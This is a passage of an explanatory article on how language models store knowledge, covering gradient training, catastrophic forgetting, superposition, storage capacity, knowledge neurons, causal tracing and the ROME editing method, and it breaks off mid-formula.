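# How language models store what they learn: shared weights, separate parts, and layers from successive training

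## How a language model is trained and what it means to store knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes by choosing one token after another. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Small models have a few billion weights.

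If a language model correctly completes "The capital of Kenya is" with no help from the prompt, its weights must somehow hold the answer. In this sense a model stores knowledge, even though the program contains no list of facts. How that knowledge is arranged is much less clear. What a model has learned about chemistry, or in the last week of its training, might sit in a part that someone could remove while leaving the rest intact, or it might be so mixed with everything else that no such part exists.

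### Prediction and the gradient step

Most of a model's training consists of guessing the next token in existing text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give the standard formula for the error, or loss, on a text of T tokens:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum and a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6, so the loss is high when the model gave low probability to the right tokens.

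Training starts from random weights and repeats one operation, the gradient step. The computer runs the model on a batch of texts and works out the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, with the distance controlled by a setting called the learning rate. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and intermediate versions are all public. For the version with seven billion weights, a batch in the main stage held 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. At that batch size, the main stage's 5.93 trillion tokens come to roughly 1.4 million gradient steps.

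When a batch covers several subjects, the step combines them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, write the change in the weights as

Δθ = −η Σ mᵢ gᵢ

where θ stands for all the weights, η for the learning rate, mᵢ for the share of the batch that comes from subject i, and gᵢ for the average gradient on that subject's texts. (The optimisers that developers use in practice also rescale the gradient.) A weight therefore does not receive a chemistry adjustment and then a history adjustment. It receives a single adjustment, the weighted sum of both, and keeps no record of which texts contributed what.

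Different subjects may end up using different weights, since the formula alone does not force them to share. If chemistry texts produce a gradient near zero for some weight and history texts produce a large one, training will adjust that weight mainly to predict history texts. Li and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the inputs for two subjects lie in entirely separate directions, and training on one subject has no effect on the loss for the other. Only experiments can establish how closely real subjects resemble this case.

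### What a transformer contains

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of processing steps, the network layers. OLMo 2 7B, the predecessor of Olmo 3 7B and very similar in design, uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 network layers. The list is the token's running state, which researchers also call the residual stream. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, set out the arithmetic of one network layer, which comes down to two additions if one leaves out a normalisation that keeps the numbers in range:

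new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. To complete "The capital of Kenya is", the state at the word "is" must include information from both "capital" and "Kenya", and only attention can bring it there. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each token's state separately. In OLMo 2 7B, it has 11,008 neurons in each network layer, about 350,000 in total. Each neuron computes one number from the state and adds its own fixed pattern to the state, scaled by that number.

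The numbers a model computes while processing a text are its activations. They differ for every text and disappear when the computation ends, whereas the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again. The model's knowledge is therefore stored in its weights, although researchers often study it through activations.

Each network layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, so an experimenter can leave out one contribution and let the rest of the computation run. Many experiments on where knowledge is stored rely on this.

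### Mixed batches

A language model is trained in a long series of steps, each starting from the weights that the last one left. The common description of a model as learning everything "at once" is therefore not literally true, but each batch is a random sample across topics, so no subject is finished before the next begins. *Paloma* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for language models, noted that most developers randomise the order of their training texts.

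Web pages make up 76 percent of Olmo 3's main training data, academic PDFs 14 percent, program code 7 percent and mathematical web pages 2.6 percent. If the data is shuffled evenly, the average batch has about 290,000 tokens of code, 107,000 tokens of mathematical web pages and fewer than 2,000 tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. These proportions stay about the same from batch to batch throughout this training.

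Documents are also mixed within a single training sequence. Developers join them end to end and cut the result into pieces of fixed length. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) points out that a training sequence at this stage is therefore not a document. One sequence might contain the end of a recipe, a court ruling and the start of a physics lecture. In the main stage, Olmo 3's training scripts do not block attention between these documents, so it can carry information from one to the next.

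Training also mixes texts from different dates. Olmo 3's web pages come from 104 web crawls from 2013 to the end of 2024, and a single batch can contain pages from both ends of that period. A text's date therefore doesn't show when the model learned from it. Researchers need the training order for that, and most developers do not publish it. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of models that share Olmo 3's main corpus, generates its shuffle from a known seed, and its code can list the documents used in any training step.

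Developers train models on a mixture of sources because it improves performance. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026) reports that models trained on a well-chosen mixture consistently outperform models trained on a single source. It also describes a theoretical result that guarantees an advantage for joint training if the sources have enough in common and the model is large enough.

Random order is a convention, and some researchers have tried alternatives. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that training on texts in order of difficulty produced a better model than training on the same texts in random order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models went through the same sequence of learning phases with random order as with three linguistic orderings, and that differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. *Commute Your Domains* (2025)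 adds that the mixture is unlikely to stay constant anyway in a very long run over many subjects and languages. Order can therefore have some effect even within the main stage, but none of these results shows that the model stores material from different points in the run in different places.

### Where order enters

Order matters far more between stages. Developers train a model first on broad text (pretraining), then for a shorter time on selected text (mid-training), and finally on instructions and preferences (post-training). These are the stages of Olmo 3 7B in the version that reasons step by step before answering:

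| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected web text and PDFs, much more mathematics and code, questions and answers | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | One-third long scientific PDFs, two-thirds mid-training data | 50 billion tokens |
| Post-training: supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with worked reasoning and answers | 45.4 billion tokens |
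| Post-training: preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | 150,000 pairs |
| Post-training: reinforcement learning | Tasks with automatically scored answers | – |

Pretraining accounts for about 97 percent of the tokens, though this proportion varies between developers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining and 3.2 trillion in what the paper counts as mid-training.

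A short stage can greatly change a model's performance. Mid-training used under 2 percent of Olmo 3 7B's tokens, yet it raised the average score on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, rose only from 62.3 to 66.9. The gain in mathematics calls for some caution because the developers had built part of the mid-training data to resemble the problems in those tests. The model may have gained new mathematical knowledge, or it may have become better at using what it already had in the format the tests require.

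The stages also overlap, which makes it harder to separate what a model learned in each one. More than a quarter of the mid-training data is ordinary web text, which the developers kept so that the mix would not differ too much from the pretraining data. Another 14 percent is instructions and reasoning traces, which are typical of post-training data. For OLMo 2 7B, Walsh and colleagues also ran mid-training three times on differently shuffled data and averaged the resulting weights, so no single sequence of texts produced the final model.

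Li and colleagues isolated the effect of order in a controlled experiment. They trained each model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics, and changed only the schedule. With mathematics last, the model scored 36.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With mathematics first, its score reached about 18.5, then fell to 0.8 during the general-knowledge stage. Mixing the two throughout gave 27.7. MMLU scores stayed between 29 and 32 in all three cases, not far above the 25 expected from guessing, so the mathematics results are the main evidence. When the researchers kept the mixture but doubled the weight given to the mathematics loss, the model scored 38.6 on GSM8K and had the highest MMLU score of the four. The weights evidently had room for both subjects, and the collapse came from the schedule.

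### Three meanings of "layer"

Talk of "layers of knowledge" runs together three ideas.

One is depth in the network. A network layer is a physical part of the model, one of the steps built into its design. OLMo 2 7B has 32 of them.

A model's knowledge could also be grouped by the period of training in which it was learned. A training-order layer would be knowledge from one period that researchers could tell apart from earlier knowledge, or remove without harming it. Whether models contain such layers is an open question. A model's design gives no reason to expect that what it learns later will be stored in later network layers, since a gradient step ordinarily adjusts weights at every depth.

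People also use "layer" to mean a subject area, as if a model had a chemistry layer and a law layer. Whether a model stores subjects separately is independent of whether its knowledge is divided by network depth or by stage of training. For instance, chemistry might have its own neurons, scattered across all 32 network layers and shaped by every stage of training.

### Four tests of how knowledge is stored

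Researchers use four main methods to study how language models store knowledge, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from treating one method's results as if they were another's.

The first is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how work between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information in activations, and they warn that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

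For questions of storage it entitles them to rather little, because decodable does not mean separable. Knowledge is separable only if it sits in a part whose removal destroys the target and spares everything else. Suppose that a model's state had just two numbers, a and b, and that a + b indicated whether a text was about chemistry while a − b indicated whether it was about law. A probe could read both subjects perfectly, yet switching off either number would damage both. (Here one could still remove the combination a + b and keep a − b. With superposition, where a model packs more items into its neurons than it has neurons, even that may not work cleanly.)

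A probe may also detect something that the model never had to store. Ettinger and colleagues trained a lightweight text classifier to sort web pages into 24 topics, and it agreed with the reference labels 76 percent of the time. The classifier has almost no knowledge of medicine or law, but it can usually identify a page's topic from the words on it. A probe that recognises medical text in a model's activations may be relying on the same words.

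Ablation goes further by switching off or replacing part of the model and measuring what the model can no longer do. It can show that a part is necessary for some ability, and it is the most direct test of separability, but only if the researcher also checks a wide range of other abilities. Even if the model loses only that ability, the part may have held the knowledge or just passed it from elsewhere to the output. If the model loses nothing, the part may still have held the knowledge, because another part may hold a second copy.

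In editing, a researcher changes selected weights so that the model gives a different answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A successful edit shows that changing those weights is enough to change the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there, since a strong enough change in one place can override information from another. This is true even when the researcher chose where to edit by causal tracing, which finds the activations that most influence an answer.

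Brief retraining can help show whether a model still stores an ability it seems to have lost. Chen and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones, a definition that covers performance but not the weights. The model whose GSM8K score fell to 0.8 may have lost its mathematical ability, or it may have kept most of it in a form that it no longer used. If retraining restores the ability much faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time, some of it was probably still in the weights, and the forgetting was at least partly spurious. The test requires this comparison, and for individual facts the retraining data must also leave out the facts being tested, or the model may just be learning them again. Failure to recover an ability is weaker evidence that it was lost, because a different method might have recovered it.

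### Four views

Researchers hold four broad views of how models store what they learn. The first is that all knowledge shares a single set of weights, so no part of the model is devoted to one subject. The second is that individual facts are stored in specific places, where researchers can find and change them. The third is that each successive period of training adds a layer of knowledge over the earlier ones, and that later layers can be removed without harming those beneath. The fourth is that knowledge is divided according to how the training text presented it, so a model may store the same fact separately for each form in which it appeared.

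## The case that all knowledge shares one set of weights

On the shared-weights view, each weight contributes to many facts and skills, and each fact depends on many weights. The combined gradient step gives this view some initial support, but it does not force subjects to share weights. Stronger support comes from how networks forget and from the arithmetic of fitting many facts into a limited number of weights.

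### Forgetting in early neural networks

The view is older than language models. In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists modelled human memory with small neural networks, and in 1989 McCloskey and Cohen reported that new training could quickly erase what such a network had already learned. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes one of McCloskey and Cohen's experiments. The two researchers trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell to 20 percent within five trials, to 1 percent after ten, and to zero after 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list forget the first list much more gradually.

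McCloskey and Cohen traced the problem to the single set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalise, because a change that improves one answer also changes the answers to similar questions. For the same reason, learning new material can spoil old answers. French argued that the damage depends on how much the activation patterns for old and new items overlap. He modified the training procedure so that each item activated fewer units, which greatly reduced forgetting as long as the network did not have to learn too many items. Other researchers found that networks with such sparse patterns generalised less well to new examples.

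In *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) described a remedy that keeps the weights shared. In interleaved learning, a network sees each item many times, mixed with other items, and changes its weights only slightly each time. The weights then come to reflect what the items have in common. For instance, much of what people know about robins comes from experience with other birds and animals, and a network that learns about robins alongside herons and sparrows can learn what they have in common from all three. The paper proposed that this is why the brain has a second, faster memory system, the hippocampus. It stores new experiences quickly, in patterns that overlap little, and reinstates them over time so that the neocortex can absorb them gradually. A language model in pretraining has no such second system,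 but shuffling its training data into batches interleaves what it learns.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) took the view furthest in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They started from an assumption they found in everyday psychology and called propositional modularity. It holds that each belief is a distinct state, which a person can gain or lose separately and which can play a role in one inference but not in another. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

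They then built a network that appeared to have no such states. Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and one output unit, and it learned to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had only 68 connections, and many of them took part in every answer. It also correctly judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set. Next they trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no identifiable part of Network B corresponded to the extra belief. If each belief had its own part, one might have expected Network B to look like Network A with something added.

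The comparison is weakened because Ramsey and his co-authors trained Network B as a separate network instead of teaching Network A one more proposition, so some of the differences may come from the separate training run. They also argued only that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as people ordinarily think of them do not exist. They took no position on whether human memory does work that way.

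Some critics replied that the network's activation patterns could count as its beliefs, since "Dogs have fur" produced a distinctive pattern across the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a person goes on believing that kangaroos are marsupials while thinking about something else, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network processes the relevant input. Likewise, if each fact in a language model produced a distinct activation pattern, the facts could be decoded from the activations, but that would not make them separable in the weights.

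### A linear memory

A small mathematical model shows how many facts can share the same weights and still come out more or less intact. In a linear memory, each fact consists of a key k, a list of numbers that represents the question, and a value v, a list of numbers that represents the answer. The memory is a grid of weights:

W = Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

The term vᵢ kᵢᵀ multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, so each fact usually adds something to every weight in the grid. To look up fact j, one multiplies W by its key. If all keys have length 1, the result is

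W kⱼ = vⱼ + Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ), with the sum running over all the other facts

The first term is the wanted value, and the rest is crosstalk. Each other value contributes to the answer in proportion to the dot product kᵢ · kⱼ, which measures how much its key overlaps with the query's key.

Suppose the memory holds two facts with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The overlap between the keys is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so a query for fact 1 returns v₁ + 0.6 v₂, which is the full right answer plus 60% of the wrong one.

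Crosstalk is far smaller when keys have many dimensions. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of OLMo 2 7B's token state typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so a query for one fact would bring back less than 2 percent of any other fact.

These small leaks add up, but the memory can tolerate many of them. Suppose it holds 100,000 facts with random keys and values, far more than the 4,096 that could have exactly perpendicular keys. The combined crosstalk in a typical answer is then about five times as long as the wanted value, but it points in a random direction, so it resembles no particular wrong answer. If we take the dot product of the result with every stored value, the right value scores close to 1 and a typical wrong one scores about 0.08 above or below zero. The highest wrong score is only around a third. A language model chooses its next token in a similar way,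 by comparing its final state with a direction for each token in its vocabulary.

A transformer's MLP neurons behave somewhat like a store of keys and values, although a transformer is not a linear memory. Each neuron's key is the direction it responds to, and its value is the pattern it adds. Real keys are also not random. The keys for Kenya and Tanzania are presumably more similar than those for Kenya and calculus, which would make crosstalk worst between related facts.

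### The interference rule

A similar calculation shows what learning one fact does to another. Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the loss on facts a and b. A step on fact b changes the weights from θ to θ − η g_b, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in the loss on fact a is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

change in loss on a ≈ g_a · (−η g_b) = −η (g_a · g_b)

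If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning b also improves a. If they are perpendicular, learning b has no effect on a, to a first approximation. If they point in opposing directions, learning b damages a. Practical optimisers rescale the gradients, which complicates the rule somewhat.

For the linear memory, one can work out the dot product exactly. Let e be the error on a fact, meaning the answer the memory gives minus the correct one. With a squared-error loss,

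g_a · g_b = (e_a · e_b)(k_a · k_b)

Interference therefore depends on key overlap, as crosstalk does. If the memory already answers fact a perfectly, e_a is zero and this first-order effect disappears. A smaller effect remains, proportional to the square of the key overlap, and it can only make the perfect answer worse. The damage from one small step is slight, but it can become serious over many steps on other facts.

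In the two-fact example, suppose the memory holds only fact 1 and then trains on fact 2 alone until it recalls that fact perfectly. A query for fact 1 now returns 0.64 v₁ + 0.6 v₂, so the original answer is barely ahead of the new one. This is a mild version of the forgetting McCloskey and Cohen saw.

Now suppose training returns to fact 1 until its answer is perfect again, then to fact 2, and keeps alternating. Each round reduces the remaining error on fact 1 to 36 percent of what it was, so after five rounds it is less than 1 percent of its original size. The memory ends up answering both queries correctly, although the keys overlap as much as before. Its first column of weights is then v₁, and its second is 1.25 v₂ − 0.75 v₁. The second column depends on both facts, because its v₁ term cancels the crosstalk from fact 1.

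Interleaving thus protects old knowledge by finding one set of weights that works for both old and new knowledge, without separating the two. This fits the experiment by Li and colleagues, where mixing general text with mathematics prevented the collapse in mathematical ability.

### Superposition

The linear memory stores more facts than it has dimensions by giving them keys that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the corresponding arrangement in a neural network, where each item has its own direction across many shared neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gave the idea its current form and showed that small networks learn this arrangement when only a few items are active at a time.

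A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions. If the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lemma is only about geometry and does not guarantee that a trained transformer can use all those directions.

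The smallest interesting case has three items and two neurons. The items point in directions 120 degrees apart, and each item has a detector that measures how far the neurons' state points in that item's direction, treating negative values as zero. When one item is active, its detector reads 1 and the other two get −0.5, which becomes zero. When two items are active, their detectors each read 0.5 and the third reads zero. When all three are active, they cancel out and every detector reads zero.

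Facts can share neurons and remain distinguishable only if they seldom occur together. Language may suit this arrangement well because any one text needs few facts. A passage about Kenyan geography, for example, rarely involves enzyme chemistry or contract law.

### How facts accumulate during pretraining

If facts share weights, ordinary training on unrelated text should gradually wear away a newly learned fact. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this on an earlier OLMo model with seven billion weights. The researchers resumed its pretraining from three points in the original run and, every 100 steps, replaced part of a batch with passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In some runs the model saw the same passage ten times, in others a paraphrase each time, and in others the passage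 only once. The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to key phrases, in the original wording and in new sentences.

Each encounter with a fact raised the probability the model gave it almost at once, and the probability fell again as training continued on other text. The gain faded quickly at first and then more slowly, with about as much of it disappearing between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The paper calls this a power law, although the line it fits is logarithmic in time. A model learned a fact by accumulating these small gains faster than it lost them.

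The interference rule predicts this decline. The later text was ordinary pretraining data that did not correct the invented facts, but training on it still weakened the model's recall of them. Chang and colleagues measured only the model's outputs, so their results cannot show whether later steps overwrote a fact or just made it harder to retrieve.

Repetition and batch size both affected how long the gains lasted. Identical passages produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups were at a similar level. When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each encounter had a larger immediate effect, presumably because the passage made up more of the batch. But the gains faded faster, and the estimated amount of further training needed to erase them fell by a factor of dozens. The researchers suggest that a model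 can learn a fact only if the fact recurs before the gain from the previous encounter has disappeared, which would help explain why models know so little about obscure subjects.

Average measures of performance can hide this kind of loss. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained the small model GPT-2 on one large collection of text and then on a similar one. Its average prediction error on the first collection kept falling during the second stage, but the model became worse at recalling people, places and other named entities that were common in the first collection and rarer in the second, and it was slow to regain this ability. The interference rule can account for both results. Most sentences depend on grammar and common phrases, where the two collections would push the weights in the same direction, while little other text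 reinforces a rare name.

### What the facts share

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied what a model has to learn before it can recall anything. They trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, and tested them on wordings they had not seen. The models first learned which answers were common overall. Their performance then plateaued for a long time before they began to learn facts about individuals. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

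During the plateau, the models were learning to look facts up. Attention has to gather the parts of a person's name into one token's state, where the MLP parts can respond to it, and later attention has to bring the right attribute to where the model needs it. To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models from scratch with attention patterns imposed from a model that had already passed the plateau. The new models had no plateau.

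One retrieval mechanism apparently serves everyone in the data, which is some of the best evidence for sharing. Models learned faster if they saw a small group of people first and the full population later, which suggests that a mechanism learned on a few people also works for the rest. Removing it should therefore damage recall in general. But the result also suggests that different parts of the model have different functions, since attention looks up the content and the MLP parts hold most of it.

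When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on new people, their knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention showed the same behaviour, so the damage was probably in the MLPs. Mixing in old biographies helped but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no such collapse. The linear memory behaves the same way, because a fact it already recalls correctly produces almost no error and so almost no change in the weights.

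The models also began to give confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people when they learned the facts about familiar ones. A shared memory would explain this, because an unfamiliar key retrieves a mixture of the values whose keys overlap with it, rather than an empty slot.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, derived a similar pattern of forgetting mathematically for a simplified one-layer transformer. In their model, each token in a question raises or lowers the score of each possible answer, and attention determines how much each token counts. No fact has an entry of its own. Every John in the data shares the same contributions from the token "John", and the model identifies a particular John only by combining these with the contributions from the rest of the name.

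If such a model continues training on new facts alone, its weights move towards a state that depends only on the new data, and the old facts eventually disappear. A common countermeasure is a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that this slows forgetting but leaves the end point about the same. Replaying old data moves the end point itself, because the weights then settle on a compromise:

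target = (1 − α) × old associations + α × new associations

where α is the share of new data in the mix. This is the mathematics of interleaved learning in another form.

The derivation rests on strong simplifications, and the claim about penalties is partly a judgement about how strong a penalty could usefully be. But experiments on Pythia-160M, a small multilayer transformer, were consistent with it. The penalty delayed forgetting without changing the final result, while training on a mix with as little as 10 percent old data preserved a substantial amount of old knowledge. Replaying one biography for everyone also worked better than replaying two for half the people. Replay seems to protect mainly the facts it repeats, even though all the facts share weights.

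### How much the weights can hold

Measurements of storage capacity also support this case. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns that could help with prediction. A model can predict such data better than chance only by memorising it, so the improvement in its predictions measures how many bits it has stored. As the datasets grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

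When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models again memorised specific passages until they ran out of capacity. With more data than that, they retained less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns, which looks like competition for the same limited capacity.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on estimating the size of models from what they know, reports that earlier work found models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The latest figure, from October 2026, is at the lower end of that range. Basareh and colleagues trained very small transformers on random facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the smallest model that could learn every fact in a set. For the larger sets, the models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. They also found that each extra dimension in a token's state multiplied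 the number of facts the model could hold. A model with one network layer and 19 numbers per state learned 49,920 facts.

At about 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion weights could store about 14 billion bits. Each fact in the largest set contained about 14 bits, so the model could store roughly a billion such facts. OLMo 2 7B has about 350,000 MLP neurons, so that would be nearly 3,000 facts per neuron. This is a large extrapolation from tiny models, but it makes it very hard to believe that each fact has its own neuron.

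The figure does not prove that facts are spread across the whole network, however. Every MLP neuron in OLMo 2 7B has more than 8,000 weights of its own, so in principle a single neuron could hold over a thousand facts by itself. The experiment's design is a further complication, because each person or place had its own token, with its own row of weights in the table that turns tokens into numbers. In the largest model, this table contained 99 percent of the weights, so most of the storage consisted of numbers attached to particular entities, even though each entity appeared in several facts.

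### Predictions for ablation and later training

If all knowledge shares one set of weights, ablating (switching off) any sizeable group of neurons should damage many subjects at once, and removing a group should never destroy one subject and spare the rest.

In the example of three items and two neurons, suppose item 1 lies along the first neuron's axis. Switching off the second neuron leaves item 1 unaffected, but items 2 and 3 then produce the same state, so the network can no longer distinguish them. Switching off the first neuron instead erases item 1 and lowers the detector outputs for items 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.75. Neither neuron stores only one item, and losing either one damages some items more than others. The shared-weights view is therefore compatible with an ablation that hurts knowledge of chemistry more than law, but not with one that removes knowledge of chemistry and leaves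 everything else unchanged.

If all knowledge shares one set of weights, later training should damage an old fact to the extent that the fact's gradient conflicts with those of the new material. When the model learned the fact should not matter in itself. Old facts should survive if later texts keep repeating them, and even a recent fact should fade if it never recurs. Narrow training should do more harm than mixed training, and adding old material should reduce the harm. Forgotten facts need not vanish completely, since even some early networks that seemed to have lost everything relearned it quickly.

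The weak point in the argument is the inference from shared neurons to inseparable knowledge. In the linear memory, every fact can contribute to every weight, yet anyone who knows the key and value of fact 1 can delete it by subtracting v₁ k₁ᵀ from W. In the two-fact example, a query for fact 2 returned v₂ + 0.6 v₁ before the deletion and returns exactly v₂ afterwards. Fact 1 was therefore separable as a direction in the weights, though inspecting individual neurons or weights would not reveal it.

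Ramsey and colleagues considered an objection of this kind. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, where nobody could find it by casual inspection, but someone who understood the system could still erase it without changing any other sentence. They conceded that their networks might contain a similar hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. In 1990 they could reasonably reply that critics had given no reason to think such a code existed. The linear memory provides a reason, although its builder knows every key and value from the start, which nobody does for a trained language model.

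## The case that facts have identifiable locations

To delete a fact from a trained language model as cleanly as from a linear memory, a researcher would first have to find the fact's key or its equivalent. If facts have identifiable locations, this is possible. A model's knowledge that the Space Needle is in Seattle, for example, would depend on a small part of the network that a researcher could find and then switch off or rewrite. That part might be a neuron, a layer or a direction in the weights, and the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

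### Key-value memories and knowledge neurons

The modern version of this view began with a likeness between two formulas, which Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) described in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, the MLP part of a network layer computes

MLP output = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is a token's state, kᵢ is the direction that neuron i responds to, vᵢ is the pattern the neuron adds, and f is a simple function that, in early designs, turns negative numbers into zero. The formula is almost the same as that of an artificial memory with one slot per neuron. The main difference is that the memory's slots share a fixed total of activation, whereas any number of MLP neurons can be strongly active at once.

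Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key captures one or more patterns in the preceding text, and that each value represents the tokens likely to come next. For example, a neuron might respond to text about Seattle landmarks and make "Needle" more likely after "Space". However, a neuron that responds to several unrelated patterns is not the location of any one of them.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for particular facts. They used gradients to score how much each neuron contributed to the right answer in fill-in-the-blank sentences, and called the neurons they identified knowledge neurons. Suppressing these neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The researchers also tried to use the neurons to update and erase facts, in case studies they described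 as preliminary.

Rewriting facts this way had little effect in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to replace true answers with false ones. After the edits, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 28.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.2 percent before. The method might have worked better on BERT, the fill-in-the-blank model it was designed for.

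### Causal tracing on one fact

Meng and colleagues proposed another way to locate facts, causal tracing, which compares three runs of a model on the same sentence. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3 percent. The experimenter saves all the activations.
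2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers that represent the tokens of "The Space Needle". The model loses much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1 percent.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one network layer the experimenter replaces the damaged state with the saved one. The rest of the computation then runs as usual.

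The result is the difference between the last two runs:

recovery = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

If restoring one state raised the probability to 40 percent, the recovery would be 39.9 percentage points. The experimenter repeats this for every token and every network layer to map where restoring a state helps most. When tracing the MLP parts, researchers often restore five or ten neighbouring network layers together, which limits the map's precision.

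Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single state recovered up to 8.7 of those points, with the peak at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) and network layer 15 of 48. Restoring only what the MLP parts had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States near the end of the network also mattered at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from there.

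A further test supported a role for the MLPs. The researchers froze the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in their corrupted form, then restored states as before. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer helped, so their effect had depended on later MLPs.

Based on this, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle of the network read a representation of the subject and add properties the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. In a model of this kind, a token's state can include information only from that token and earlier ones. At "Needle", the model has not yet processed "is in the city of", so it would have to retrieve facts about the Space Needle before it could use those words to select the relevant one.

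### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Tracing involves only activations, so Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether the weights of the middle MLPs store the facts. ROME treats W, the second weight matrix of one MLP, as a linear memory that maps keys to values. The key is the pattern of activity across all of that MLP's neurons, rather than any single neuron, and the value is what the MLP adds to the token's state.

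To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the neuron activity at the last token. This gives the key, k*. It then searches for a value, v*, that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower. Finally, ROME changes the weights:

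new W = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

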